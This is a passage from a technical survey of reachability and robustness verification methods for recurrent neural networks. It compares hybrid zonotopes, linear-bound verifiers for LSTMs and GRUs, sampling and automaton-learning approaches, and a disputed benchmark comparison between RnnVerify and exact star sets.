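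Ranking the units requires lower and upper bounds on their inputs. Computing exact bounds would mean solving two mixed-integer programs per unit, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN, which propagates linear bounds and can run on graphics processors. Loose bounds may make a stable ReLU look unstable, which adds an unnecessary binary weight. But the resulting set is still exact if the limit is high enough for all units that look unstable.

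Raising the limit can only shrink the over-approximation or leave it unchanged. Zhang and Xu tried five limits on a recurrent network of ten memory units that imitates a simple controlled system. The reachable set they computed at step 5 became smaller as the limit rose.

### The two carts

Zhang and Xu's main example is the closed loop with the two carts, which has four memory units for the motion and eight for the controller. At the start, the first cart's position is between −1.5 and −1 and the second's is between 0.5 and 1. Both velocities are between 0.25 and 0.5. They count the start as step 1 and compute the reachable sets for steps 2 to 5.

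| Step | ReLUs in memory units so far | Unstable ReLUs so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 |
| 4 | 36 | 6 |
| 5 | 48 | 9 |

By step 5 the networks have updated their 12 memory units four times, but only nine of the 48 ReLUs involved are unstable. The state-pair set therefore needs nine binary weights, 36 continuous weights and 27 constraints beyond those that describe the starting set. All the sets are exact with a limit of nine, but with a limit of two they are larger and contain the exact sets.

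For the backward computation, Zhang and Xu choose an unsafe region where both carts are close to position 0, the first moving forward at 0.06 to 0.12 and the second moving backward at 0.28 to 0.36. They look for starting states only within the original starting set, which keeps the state-pair set small. Their general description also applies ReLU to the network's outputs, but ReLU cannot produce the second cart's negative velocity, so the example probably uses a linear output.

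Zhang and Xu give no running times and test no other tool. Their example shows that their method can compute exact forward and backward sets for a small closed loop, but not whether hybrid zonotopes are faster than stars. A comparison should have been feasible, because nine unstable ReLUs allow at most 512 convex pieces, far fewer than the 4,181 stars that Tran and colleagues computed in about six minutes. However, the star method would first need a way to link each input to the previous output.

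## What works for LSTM and GRU networks?

Star sets and hybrid zonotopes can be exact for ReLU networks because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. LSTM and GRU networks use sigmoid and tanh, which are curved, and also multiply memory values by gates, so no finite number of splits turns them into linear pieces. Verifiers for these networks therefore enclose every curve and every product between linear bounds, and most research since 2019 has focused on tightening these bounds.

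### What the gates add

An LSTM computes three gates and some new content from the current input and the previous hidden state:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

It then updates its two state vectors, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$:

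$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The forget gate $f_t$ controls what the cell keeps, the input gate $i_t$ controls what it writes, and the output gate $o_t$ controls what it passes on.

Each memory unit computes three products per step, and both factors of each product can be uncertain. These products would be a problem even without the curved activation functions. Suppose a gate can be anything from 0 to 1 and the content anything from −1 to 1. The product is 0 for any content when the gate is 0, but equals the content when the gate is 1. No single plane fits both cases, because a linear formula changes with the content at the same rate whatever the gate's value.

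A GRU computes its new hidden state as a mixture of the old state and new content, $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot n_t$, and a second gate limits how much of the old state enters $n_t$. These are products of the same kind, and they also occur in state-space models such as Mamba, where the current input determines how much of the old state to keep.

### Lines for curves, planes for products

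Take tanh for an argument $v$ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic records only that the result lies between −0.76 and 0.76. Two parallel lines describe it much better:

$$0.816\,v - 0.055 \;\le\; \tanh(v) \;\le\; 0.816\,v + 0.055$$

The upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again near $v = 0.46$. The lower line is its mirror image. The lines are only 0.11 apart, and they still show that the result increases with $v$.

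A product of two quantities needs planes instead of lines. For $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, one valid pair is

$$-0.13x + 0.25y - 0.18 \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; 0.13x + 0.25y + 0.18$$

At $x = y = 0$, where the true value is 0, the planes give a range of −0.18 to 0.18. Interval arithmetic gives −0.56 to 0.56 everywhere. Good planes are hard to find because they have no simple formula, unlike the best lines for ReLU or tanh. An LSTM with 32 memory units that runs for seven steps needs one plane above and one below each of up to 672 products.

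To bound an output, the verifier works backward from the last step. It replaces the final hidden state with planes that bound it in terms of the output gate's argument and the cell state, then replaces the cell state with planes in the quantities one step earlier. The gates' arguments are linear in the input and the previous hidden state, so the verifier can repeat the substitution until only the inputs are left. To get an upper bound for the whole expression, it must use the lower bound of any quantity with a negative coefficient.

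For example, let $a$ and $b$ both equal $\tanh(v)$, with $v$ between −1 and 1, and let the next step compute $2a - b$. The true maximum of $2a - b$ is 0.76. Interval arithmetic gives 2.28, because it combines the largest $a$ with the smallest $b$. Substituting the upper line for $a$ and the lower line for $b$ gives $2(0.816v + 0.055) - (0.816v - 0.055) = 0.816v + 0.165$, which is at most 0.98.

These methods mostly address local robustness over a fixed horizon, a much narrower question than reachability from a large set of states. They bound the outputs by computing ranges for the hidden and cell states. These ranges over-approximate the reachable sets, but only for a small neighbourhood of one input sequence. The same procedure is valid for larger input sets, but the bounds soon become too loose to be useful. If $v$ ranges from −5 to 5 instead of −1 to 1, the gap between the lines that bound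 tanh grows from 0.11 to 0.96, nearly half of tanh's output range.

### The first certified radii

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) derived such bounds for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. They believed that no earlier method gave guarantees for recurrent networks, and RNSVerify's developers held a similar belief that year. POPQORN finds the planes by gradient descent, which improves a candidate in many small steps. It then searches for the certified radius, which is the largest disturbance $\varepsilon$ at which the lower bound on the correct answer's score is at least as high as the upper bound on every other score.

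They tested it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 strips, which the network reads as a sequence. They also ran an attack that looks for small changes to the image that produce a wrong answer. The smallest change that can fool the network lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest change the attack found. The table gives averages for LSTMs with 32 memory units, where $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel.

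| Steps | Certified radius | Size of the attack | Attack divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

As the number of steps rises from 4 to 14, the certified radius halves, but the attack needs slightly larger changes to succeed. The growing gap between the two is therefore probably due mostly to looser bounds rather than a weaker network, though a better attack might close part of it. The computation was also slow, taking about four hours for 1,000 images at 4 steps and a day at 14, with 16 graphics processors.

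Ko and colleagues also computed radii for single frames to find out which parts of a sequence matter most. For digits recorded as pen movements, later points had larger radii than earlier ones, which they attribute to late points having less influence on the digit's shape. For a network that classifies questions, words such as "name" and "mountain" had some of the smallest radii. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021), a later certification method, also identifies the most sensitive word in a sentence, as a step towards more interpretable systems.

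I would be careful with this reading of the radii, because a small radius can also result from a loose bound.

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on strips of images, with smaller radii for earlier frames. They attribute this to the verifier, whose early errors affect the result most. A radius for one word covers only small shifts of the vector that encodes the word, not swapping the word for another. A radius for a single frame does not cover changes to several frames at once, the kind of attack that *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) addresses.

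### Choosing planes that help the proof

Ryou and colleagues replace the slow search for planes with a small linear program. Their verifier, PROVER, picks 100 random points in the range of the two factors. The linear program finds the plane that lies below the product at all these points and as close to it as possible. Between the points, the plane may still rise above the product. PROVER therefore computes exactly how far it rises at most, by checking the corners and every point where the derivatives vanish, and lowers the plane by that amount. More sample points bring the result closer to the best possible plane.

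But the tightest plane for each product does not always give the best bound on the output. PROVER can therefore compute five candidate planes per bound, four of them from samples in triangular parts of the range. It uses a weighted average of the five, which is a valid bound because each candidate is valid. Gradient descent adjusts the weights for all products together until the proof succeeds or the program reaches its limit.

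In the paper's small worked example, this raises the lower bound on the difference between two scores from −0.11 to 0.01, which is enough for a proof. However, one of the printed lower planes is not a lower bound, because it equals −0.29 at a corner of its range where the product is −0.55. This error in the example does not show that the program is unsound.

On an LSTM with 32 memory units and seven steps, PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN for every frame. For changes to the first frame, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with weighted planes, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. The comparison used only ten images because POPQORN was slow.

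Further tests on MNIST changed one dimension of the network at a time, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for all frames:

| Steps | Memory units per layer | Layers | Proved, weighted planes | Proved, single planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 91% | 89% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 63% | 56% |

Quadrupling the number of memory units did not reduce the share of proofs, but adding three steps cut it from 91% to 63%. Weighted planes helped most in networks with several layers, where Ryou and colleagues suspect that the additional weights give the optimiser more freedom.

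PROVER also verified speech classifiers, which its developers describe as a first for LSTMs. One network had two LSTM layers of 50 units and recognised 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. PROVER proved it robust on 75% of the tested recordings at a disturbance of −110 decibels relative to the recording's peak, and on 46% at −100. At −100 decibels, each value in the recording can change by at most a hundred-thousandth of the peak, which is less than one step of the common 16-bit audio format and therefore too small for such a file to store.

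The proofs for a smaller network that recognised spoken digits covered larger disturbances. With single planes, PROVER proved 86% of cases at −90 decibels and 70% at −80. Before the network receives the sound, a program converts it into energy at different frequencies, using squares and logarithms. When Ryou and colleagues used interval arithmetic for these two operations, the shares fell to 61% and 20%, so much of the precision depended on how the calculations before the first LSTM step were bounded.

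### Bounding the difference between two networks

Engineers often compress a network to fit it on a phone, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) checks whether the compressed network can differ from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ on a given set of inputs. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the difference between outputs, not the change to the input.

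A verifier for single networks could bound each network's output separately and subtract the ranges, but it would lose the relation between the two outputs. Suppose a sigmoid receives $x$ in the original network and $x + 0.1$ in the compressed one, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Subtracting the two ranges gives a difference between −0.44 and 0.48, while the true difference $\sigma(x + 0.1) - \sigma(x)$ lies between 0.019 and 0.025. DiffRNN gets close to the true range because it directly bounds the difference between each pair of matching units and passes that bound on to the next step.

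Each difference between products in an LSTM involves four variables. DiffRNN searches numerically for the minimum and maximum of this difference, then checks the resulting bounds with dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints. If the check fails, DiffRNN widens the bounds until they pass. Mohammadinejad and colleagues added a similar check to POPQORN because the planes it finds by gradient descent can contain numerical errors.

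They rounded the weights of trained networks from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove that the outputs stayed close. They used MNIST and measurements from phones worn at the waist, from which a network recognises activities such as walking or sitting. Each row of the table covers 600 problems.

| Network and data | Steps | Allowed difference | Proved by DiffRNN | Proved by POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
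| Plain recurrent, MNIST | 4 to 14 | 1 | 502 | 141 |
| Plain recurrent, activities | 3 to 11 | 2 | 598 | 478 |
| LSTM, activities | 3 to 11 | 0.1 | 600 | 0 |

(For POPQORN on MNIST, the text of the paper gives 156, but the individual results add up to 141.)

DiffRNN's 600-to-0 result against POPQORN is little evidence of how well POPQORN verifies robustness. POPQORN is designed for one network, and here it had to treat two networks as one large one and subtract their outputs. Even for two identical networks, it could not prove that their outputs differed by less than 2. DiffRNN also uses POPQORN to bound the values in the original network, so it is partly an extension of POPQORN.

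On LSTMs for MNIST, with 4 to 14 steps, neither tool proved any cases. DiffRNN's bounds became loose after two steps, which also slowed down dReal. Mohammadinejad and colleagues say their method is limited to one layer and about 20 steps. The paper lists average times of 11,820 to 34,766 seconds for the LSTMs that DiffRNN did verify. These are probably totals for 100 problems, since the time limit was 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) per problem.

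### Splitting the units that matter most

Lin and Hong address robustness, starting from POPQORN's linear bounds. Their program splits a unit only when these bounds fail. They make single ReLUs exact by treating negative and positive inputs separately.

The difficulty is choosing which unit to split, since a network with 64 memory units over 45 steps has 2,880 candidates. Lin and Hong rank the candidates with SHAP, a method that assigns each hidden value a share of the network's score for the correct answer. They consider only units whose range includes both negative and positive values, keep the five with the largest shares and split them in order of time. After each split, the program recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both resulting cases. It makes at most 31 splits, the number in a complete tree with five levels.

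Splitting the input range at zero does not make the linear bounds on tanh exact, and zero may be a poor place to split. On the range from −0.1 to 3, the area between the best upper and lower lines is about 1.39. Splitting at 0 reduces it only to 1.22, because nearly the whole curve stays in one piece, while splitting at 1 reduces it to 0.27. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong therefore look for the split point that leaves the smallest area.

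The experiments used plain recurrent networks and two data sets: CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and MNIST digits recorded as pen strokes. For each of 50 samples, $\varepsilon$ was raised from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, and splitting was then tried at that value. The table shows how many of the failed samples could be proved robust with splitting. There were 50 failures in every case except one, which had 43.

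| Data | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | Tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 24 (of 43) | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| MNIST strokes | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| MNIST strokes | 45 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 6 |

Splitting helps less on longer sequences, because a few splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. The counts may also overstate the improvement. The original bounds had proved the same sample robust at an $\varepsilon$ only 0.001 smaller, unless they had already failed at 0.005. A success therefore guarantees a gain of only 0.001, and the counts don't show whether splitting would have allowed a larger one.

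Splitting always took longer than using the original bounds alone. It added more time for tanh than for ReLU, because the program has to compute new lines for tanh in every case. The SHAP ranking took longer for longer sequences, but the program computes it only once per sample. Most of the extra time went into verifying the cases.

The LSTM test was smaller, with 4 to 32 memory units and one to seven steps on MNIST images. With two steps and eight units, splitting succeeded on 38 of the 49 samples that had failed without it. With seven steps, it succeeded on 8 to 15 of 50, depending on the number of units. Each further step adds several relaxed gates, so a single split removes less of the total error.

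These LSTMs are smaller than those Ryou and colleagues verified six years earlier, which included an activity recognition network with four layers of 256 units. Both methods refine bounds after a first attempt fails, but Lin and Hong compare theirs only with POPQORN's bounds, not with PROVER. So it is unclear whether splitting a few units proves more than adjusting the planes, or whether the two would work well together.

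There is less evidence for GRUs. Ko and colleagues derive bounds for them, but their main experiments use only plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. Ryou and colleagues expect their method to extend easily to GRUs but do not test this, and Lin and Hong leave GRUs to future work.

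## What can sampling and learned abstractions show?

Linear bounds for LSTM and GRU networks often become too loose after a few steps. An engineer can instead run the network on many samples and measure how often it violates a property, or learn a simpler model from its outputs and check that model. Both approaches work for any architecture, but neither checks the network on every input. If they find no violation, the usual conclusion is that violations are rare among inputs drawn from a particular distribution, so the result depends on that distribution as well as on the network.

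### Estimating the share of dangerous memories

RNN-ProVe, a program by Marzari and Marchesini, estimates the share of an agent's possible hidden states that would make it choose a bad move in a given situation. A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for an agent that errs in 1% of these states and one that errs in 13%.

Marzari and Marchesini object that set-based methods, especially interval arithmetic, include hidden states that no real history produces. Star sets are more precise, but they usually allow any sequence of inputs, including sequences of observations that the agent's environment cannot produce.

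RNN-ProVe learns which hidden states are feasible. While the agent trains, RNN-ProVe records each environment state along with the agent's hidden state. It then trains a small feedforward network as a classifier to predict whether a hidden state can occur in a given environment state. To check a situation, it draws random vectors from the whole space of hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects and runs the agent on the rest. It estimates the probability of a bad action as the share of the remaining hidden states that lead to one.

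Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Marzari and Marchesini sketch a proof that needs only one time step and treats every hidden state as feasible. With the observation fixed, the hidden state is the only input, so computing the share means measuring the volume of inputs for which a feedforward network gives a bad output. Such a network can encode a 3SAT formula. If each assignment of true and false to the formula's variables takes up a box of the same volume, dividing the total volume of inputs that give a bad output by the volume of one box gives the number of solutions.

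Sampling avoids this difficulty by accepting a small error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share $\hat\mu$ in $n$ independent samples is likely to be from the true share $\mu$:

$$\Pr(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples are enough for an error of at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$. The number of memory units doesn't appear in the formula.

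In the paper's example, the total error may be 5% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier is wrong in 1% of its test cases, which leaves 2% for the uncertainty in that figure and 2% for the sampling. Each also gets half of the allowed failure probability of 0.001, so the formula requires $\ln(4000)/0.0008$, or 10,368 samples, for each. Marzari and Marchesini give 10,362, but the expression they print contains $\ln(2000)$, which would give only about 9,501. This slip has little effect. However, the count includes only hidden states that the classifier has accepted. In the navigation experiments it accepted about one candidate in eight, so 10,368 accepted states would require over 80,000 candidates.

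### What RNN-ProVe found

Marzari and Marchesini tested agents with GRU memory, ten for each task. In the navigation tasks, a single agent had to avoid obstacles on a grid. In BoxPushing, two agents had to push a box together, and each violated the property if it stood in front of the box and didn't push. For comparison, they computed the violating volume using the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues together with RNN-ProVe's classifier. They also sampled hidden states without the classifier. The RNN-ProVe figures below are for one million candidates and 99% confidence.

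| Task | GRU units | Linear bounds | Sampling without the classifier | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | none within 45 min | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 |
| BoxPushing, 10×10 | 16 | – | – | 1.18% ± 1.76 |
| BoxPushing, 20×20 | 32 | – | – | 1.73% ± 2.12 |

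RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds per task, presumably not counting the time to train the classifier. On the smallest grid, where feasibility could be tested exactly, the linear bounds gave 1.44% with the exact test and 1.43% with the classifier. On the 8×8 grid, violations clustered near certain obstacles, although the agents had earned good average rewards in training.

In the last three rows the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true rate could be zero. More samples wouldn't settle this for the 16×16 grid, because the classifier's error of 1.64% is part of the margin. The BoxPushing figures are for the worse of the two agents, so the chance that at least one fails could be up to twice as high.

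The linear bounds and RNN-ProVe used the same classifier, so their agreement supports the sampling but not the classifier. The classifier's error rate comes from held-out test data, while the candidates come from the whole space of hidden states, where feasible states may be much rarer. If one candidate in 100 is feasible and the classifier labels 99% of feasible and 99% of infeasible states correctly, half of the states it labels feasible are infeasible. Marzari and Marchesini also don't explain how they obtained examples of infeasible states to train the classifier.

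The percentages are also hard to interpret as volumes. These tasks have finitely many observations and actions, so they allow only finitely many histories of each length. In exact arithmetic, their hidden states are isolated points with a total volume of zero. A classifier that accepts one random vector in eight must therefore accept whole regions around the recorded states, and the percentages describe those regions.

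The certificate therefore depends on the histories that the agent produced in training. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge this and rely on exploration during training to cover enough of them. If the agent later encounters a kind of situation that it never met in training, the classifier may have rejected the resulting hidden states, in which case the estimate excludes them. The percentage also weights hidden states by volume, not by how often the agent is in them.

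### Replacing the network with an automaton

When a network reads a sequence of symbols, called a word, and outputs yes or no, a program can learn a deterministic finite automaton from it. This automaton has finitely many states and accepts or rejects each word. Standard algorithms can then check the automaton exactly for words of any length.

A method from 1996 divided the range of each memory unit into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as one state. With 50 units, even two intervals per unit give $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. When Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried the method on their networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

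They instead used L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given word belongs to the target language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network answers the first. No algorithm can answer the second for every network, because it could then check whether a network is equivalent to an automaton that rejects everything. That would decide whether the network accepts any word at all, which Bollig proves is undecidable.

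Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed automaton with a second, rough model, which groups the network's hidden states into regions. When the two models classify a word differently, the program checks how the network classifies it. If the automaton is wrong, L\* receives the word as a counterexample, and otherwise the program splits a region of the rough model. Even if the two models classify every word the same way, both may differ from the network.

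The search for disagreements exposed faults that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The network's behaviour was so irregular, however, that L\* couldn't find a good automaton for it. The last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples.

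### Checking the property on the surrogate

An automaton that stands in for a network is called a surrogate. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks the property while the surrogate is still being learned. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives an extended account of the method. The property is an automaton that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. Each time L\* proposes a surrogate, the program looks for a word that the surrogate accepts and the property forbids, and runs any such word on the network. If the network accepts the word too, the violation is real. If the network rejects it, only the surrogate is wrong, and L\* uses the word to correct it.

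Suppose the one-unit network from the earlier examples reads the letters U (+1) and D (−1) and accepts a word if its running sum ends at zero. The property forbids the network to accept words with three U's followed by two or fewer D's. L\* might propose a surrogate with the three states "0", "1" and "2 or more", where a D leads from the last state to "1". This surrogate accepts UUUDD because its last state doesn't distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 3. The network rejects the word because the sum ends at 1, so the violation is spurious, and the next surrogate needs at least a fourth state. No surrogate with finitely many states can copy the network exactly, since the sum can grow without limit.

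If the surrogate satisfies the property, the program draws random words and checks whether the surrogate accepts every one that the network accepts. It returns any disagreement to L\*. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds, which means that, at a chosen level of confidence, a random word violates the property with probability below $\varepsilon$. This follows because the surrogate rejects every forbidden word, so any violation by the network is also a disagreement.

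Drawing words and testing them directly on the network gives the same guarantee without a surrogate. The surrogate helps find violations, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues report that the combined method did better than sampling alone in their experiments. The surrogate can also show that a fault is systematic. If a violating word takes the surrogate around a loop, repeating the loop produces longer forbidden words, which the program can try on the network. The same method can check robustness to replaced, added or deleted letters. These changes suit text better than small numerical shifts do.

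*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses L\* to learn the set of violations directly, meaning the words that the network accepts and the property forbids. If the learned automaton accepts any word, the network certainly violates the property, because L\* creates an accepting state only after finding a real violation. If the automaton accepts nothing, violations have a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, with the chosen confidence. The property can be anything that a program can test word by word, even another network.

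Their method also needs fewer samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,492 words. But if none of the words violates the property, 459 are enough for a single test, because a network with a violation rate of 1% would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. Mayr and colleagues use somewhat more than 459 and increase the number with every new automaton, since each test is another chance for a wrong automaton to pass.

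All these guarantees depend on how the words are drawn. Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw words letter by letter, stopping with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 0.1, the average word has nine letters, and fewer than 3 in 100,000 words have 100 or more. A network that gave the wrong answer for every word this long could still easily pass with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

### Output ranges without access to the weights

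DeepAgn, which Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) present in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest and largest output over a set of inputs. It needs only the network's outputs, and assumes that they cannot change faster than a certain rate. A function $w$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ if

$$|w(x) - w(y)| \le K\,|x - y|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues prove that recurrent networks have such a constant for bounded inputs of a fixed length.

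DeepAgn uses the constant $K$ to bound the output at inputs it hasn't tried. Suppose the output is 0.6 at $x = 0$ and 0.8 at $x = 1$, and $K = 1$. Lines that fall toward each other from these two points with slopes of size 1 meet at $x = 0.4$ and height 0.2, so the output can't be below 0.2 between them. DeepAgn tries $x = 0.4$ next. If the output there is 0.5, the same calculation on both sides raises this lower bound to 0.35, so the minimum must lie between 0.35 and 0.5. The search continues until this gap is small enough.

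This would be a proof if $K$ were known to be large enough. DeepAgn estimates $K$ by taking the steepest slope between the points tried so far and multiplying it by a factor above 1, but a narrow dip between those points can be steeper than this estimate. In one of the paper's tests, a $K$ of 0.1 led to a false safe radius, while values of 1 or more gave the correct one. An engineer with access to the weights could compute a safe constant, but it might be too large to be useful. For the two-unit network, the simplest such calculation multiplies $K$ by 4 at every step, or by about a million over ten steps.

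The search also slows down quickly as more inputs vary, because each additional input adds another nested search. If each input needed 20 trials, six inputs would need 64 million. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues report that the time grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change. In one case study, they changed six pixels in the input to a network with LSTM layers that reads scanned words.

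Sequence length matters much less. On digit images cut into strips, the time for an LSTM with 64 units rose from 251 seconds at four strips to 492 seconds at 56 strips. For seven strips, DeepAgn gave an average safe radius of 0.40, compared with 0.02 for POPQORN and 0.71 for an attack. DeepAgn's larger radius is not a stronger guarantee than POPQORN's, because it is only as reliable as DeepAgn's estimate of $K$, while POPQORN's radius follows from bounds on the weights.

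### States that no sample reached

When the two-unit network's first input is between −1 and 1 and the rest are 0, the network reaches (1,1) at step 2 only if the first input is exactly 0.5. A star set contains this state whether or not anyone tries that input. Random sampling will practically never draw 0.5, so it would correctly suggest that (1,1) is rare, but it couldn't show whether the state is reachable.

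A surrogate needs a finite alphabet. If the alphabet allowed only −1, 0 or 1 as the first input, an automaton could reproduce the network perfectly on those inputs and still never represent (1,1), which requires a first input of 0.5. RNN-ProVe's classifier might well accept (1,1) as feasible because it lies among recorded states, but it might also accept a nearby state that cannot occur, such as (1, 1.01).

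DeepAgn could search for the smallest distance between the state at step 2 and (1,1), measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences. At the inputs −1, 0 and 1, this distance is 1. Estimating $K$ from these three points would give zero, and the search would wrongly return 1 as the smallest distance. With the correct constant, $K = 2$, the distance could fall to zero halfway between 0 and 1, so the search would test 0.5 and find that the state there is (1,1).

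How much a missed state matters depends on how the inputs arise. A low probability of failure may be enough for an agent that encounters situations at random, with much the same distribution as in training. It gives little protection to a telephone service that identifies callers by voice, because an attacker can search for a recording that fools the system.

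## What happened when tools were run on the same networks?

The clearest direct comparison of verifiers for recurrent networks uses speaker recognition, the task behind the telephone example. In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues published speaker-recognition networks along with RnnVerify, their tool that searches for invariants. Three years later, Tran and colleagues reran RnnVerify on the same networks alongside their own star-set method. The two tools gave contradictory answers on the smallest network, and nobody seems to have explained why.

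### The speaker-recognition benchmark

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks on VCTK, a collection of speech by many English speakers. Each network receives 40 numbers per time step and has one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units each. Five feedforward layers of 32 units follow, then 20 outputs, one for each speaker. The network's answer is the speaker with the highest score at the last step. $N_{4,2}$ has four units in the first recurrent layer and two in the second, and $N_{4,0}$ has no second recurrent layer. Jacoby and colleagues added a seventh, smaller network with a single hidden layer because technical limits in RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, ruled out a comparison on the other six.

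The test inputs are the 25 repeated random vectors from the star-set experiments, not recordings. For each horizon from 2 to 20 steps, Jacoby and colleagues noted which speakers ranked first and second. The query was whether the second could match or overtake the first if every number in the input could change by up to 0.01 at every step. Six networks, 25 inputs and 19 horizons give 2,850 queries.

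On the small network, RnnVerify and RNSVerify both returned "proved" for every query, but RNSVerify's running time depended far more on the horizon than RnnVerify's did. With 180 steps, RnnVerify answered one query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished the same query after 24 hours. The RnnVerify paper's claim that its tool is orders of magnitude faster than earlier work rests on this one network, since no other tool ran on the six larger networks.

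On those six, RnnVerify proved 1,919 queries and left 931 undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest about 95 minutes. In a few places it proved more queries when the horizon was longer, which Jacoby and colleagues hadn't expected. They traced this to numerical instability in the solvers it uses. They don't discuss whether the same instability could produce a false proof.

### The rerun

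Tran and colleagues reproduced RnnVerify's results almost exactly. For five of the six larger networks, both papers list how many inputs RnnVerify proved robust at each of the 19 horizons. Of these 95 counts, 90 are identical and the other five differ by one. So Tran and colleagues very probably used the same networks and inputs, and probably ran RnnVerify correctly.

The surprise came on the small network, where they could afford to compute exact star sets.

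| Steps | Proved robust by RnnVerify | Robust according to exact stars | Counterexample found by exact stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 10 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 15 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 20 | 25 | 13 | 12 |

At these four horizons, the tools disagree on 31 of 100 answers. Tran and colleagues then raised the disturbance from 0.01 to 1, which they call very large, and RnnVerify still proved all 25 inputs robust. They write that they have concerns about RnnVerify's results but do not say what they think is wrong.

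The number of violations rises and falls as the number of steps increases because each query checks only the answer at the last step. Inputs 14 and 15 are robust at 5 and 15 steps but not at 10 and 20. A proof of robustness at 20 steps therefore doesn't cover fewer steps. For some inputs, every star contains a violation, as with all 4,181 stars for input 24 at 20 steps.

### What could explain the disagreement

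The two papers describe different properties. Jacoby and colleagues ask only whether the runner-up can catch up with the top-scoring speaker, while Tran and colleagues ask whether the answer can change to any other speaker. Suppose a disturbance $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1 gives three speakers the scores $1 + d$, $0.95 + d$ and $0.9 - d$. The runner-up always stays 0.05 behind the first, so Jacoby and colleagues' property holds. But when $d = -0.1$, the third speaker scores 1 and the first only 0.9, so the answer changes and Tran and colleagues' property fails. The two tools would then be right to report opposite results.

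This would reconcile all the published answers, including RNSVerify's. However, a speaker from third place or lower would have to win in all 31 cases without the runner-up ever catching up, which seems unlikely. It seems even less likely at a disturbance of 1, although neither paper gives the range of the random inputs, so we can't tell how large that is relative to the inputs. In the one counterexample that Tran and colleagues illustrate, speaker 10 overtakes speaker 1. They don't say whether speaker 10 was the runner-up, but anyone with the network could check by running it once.

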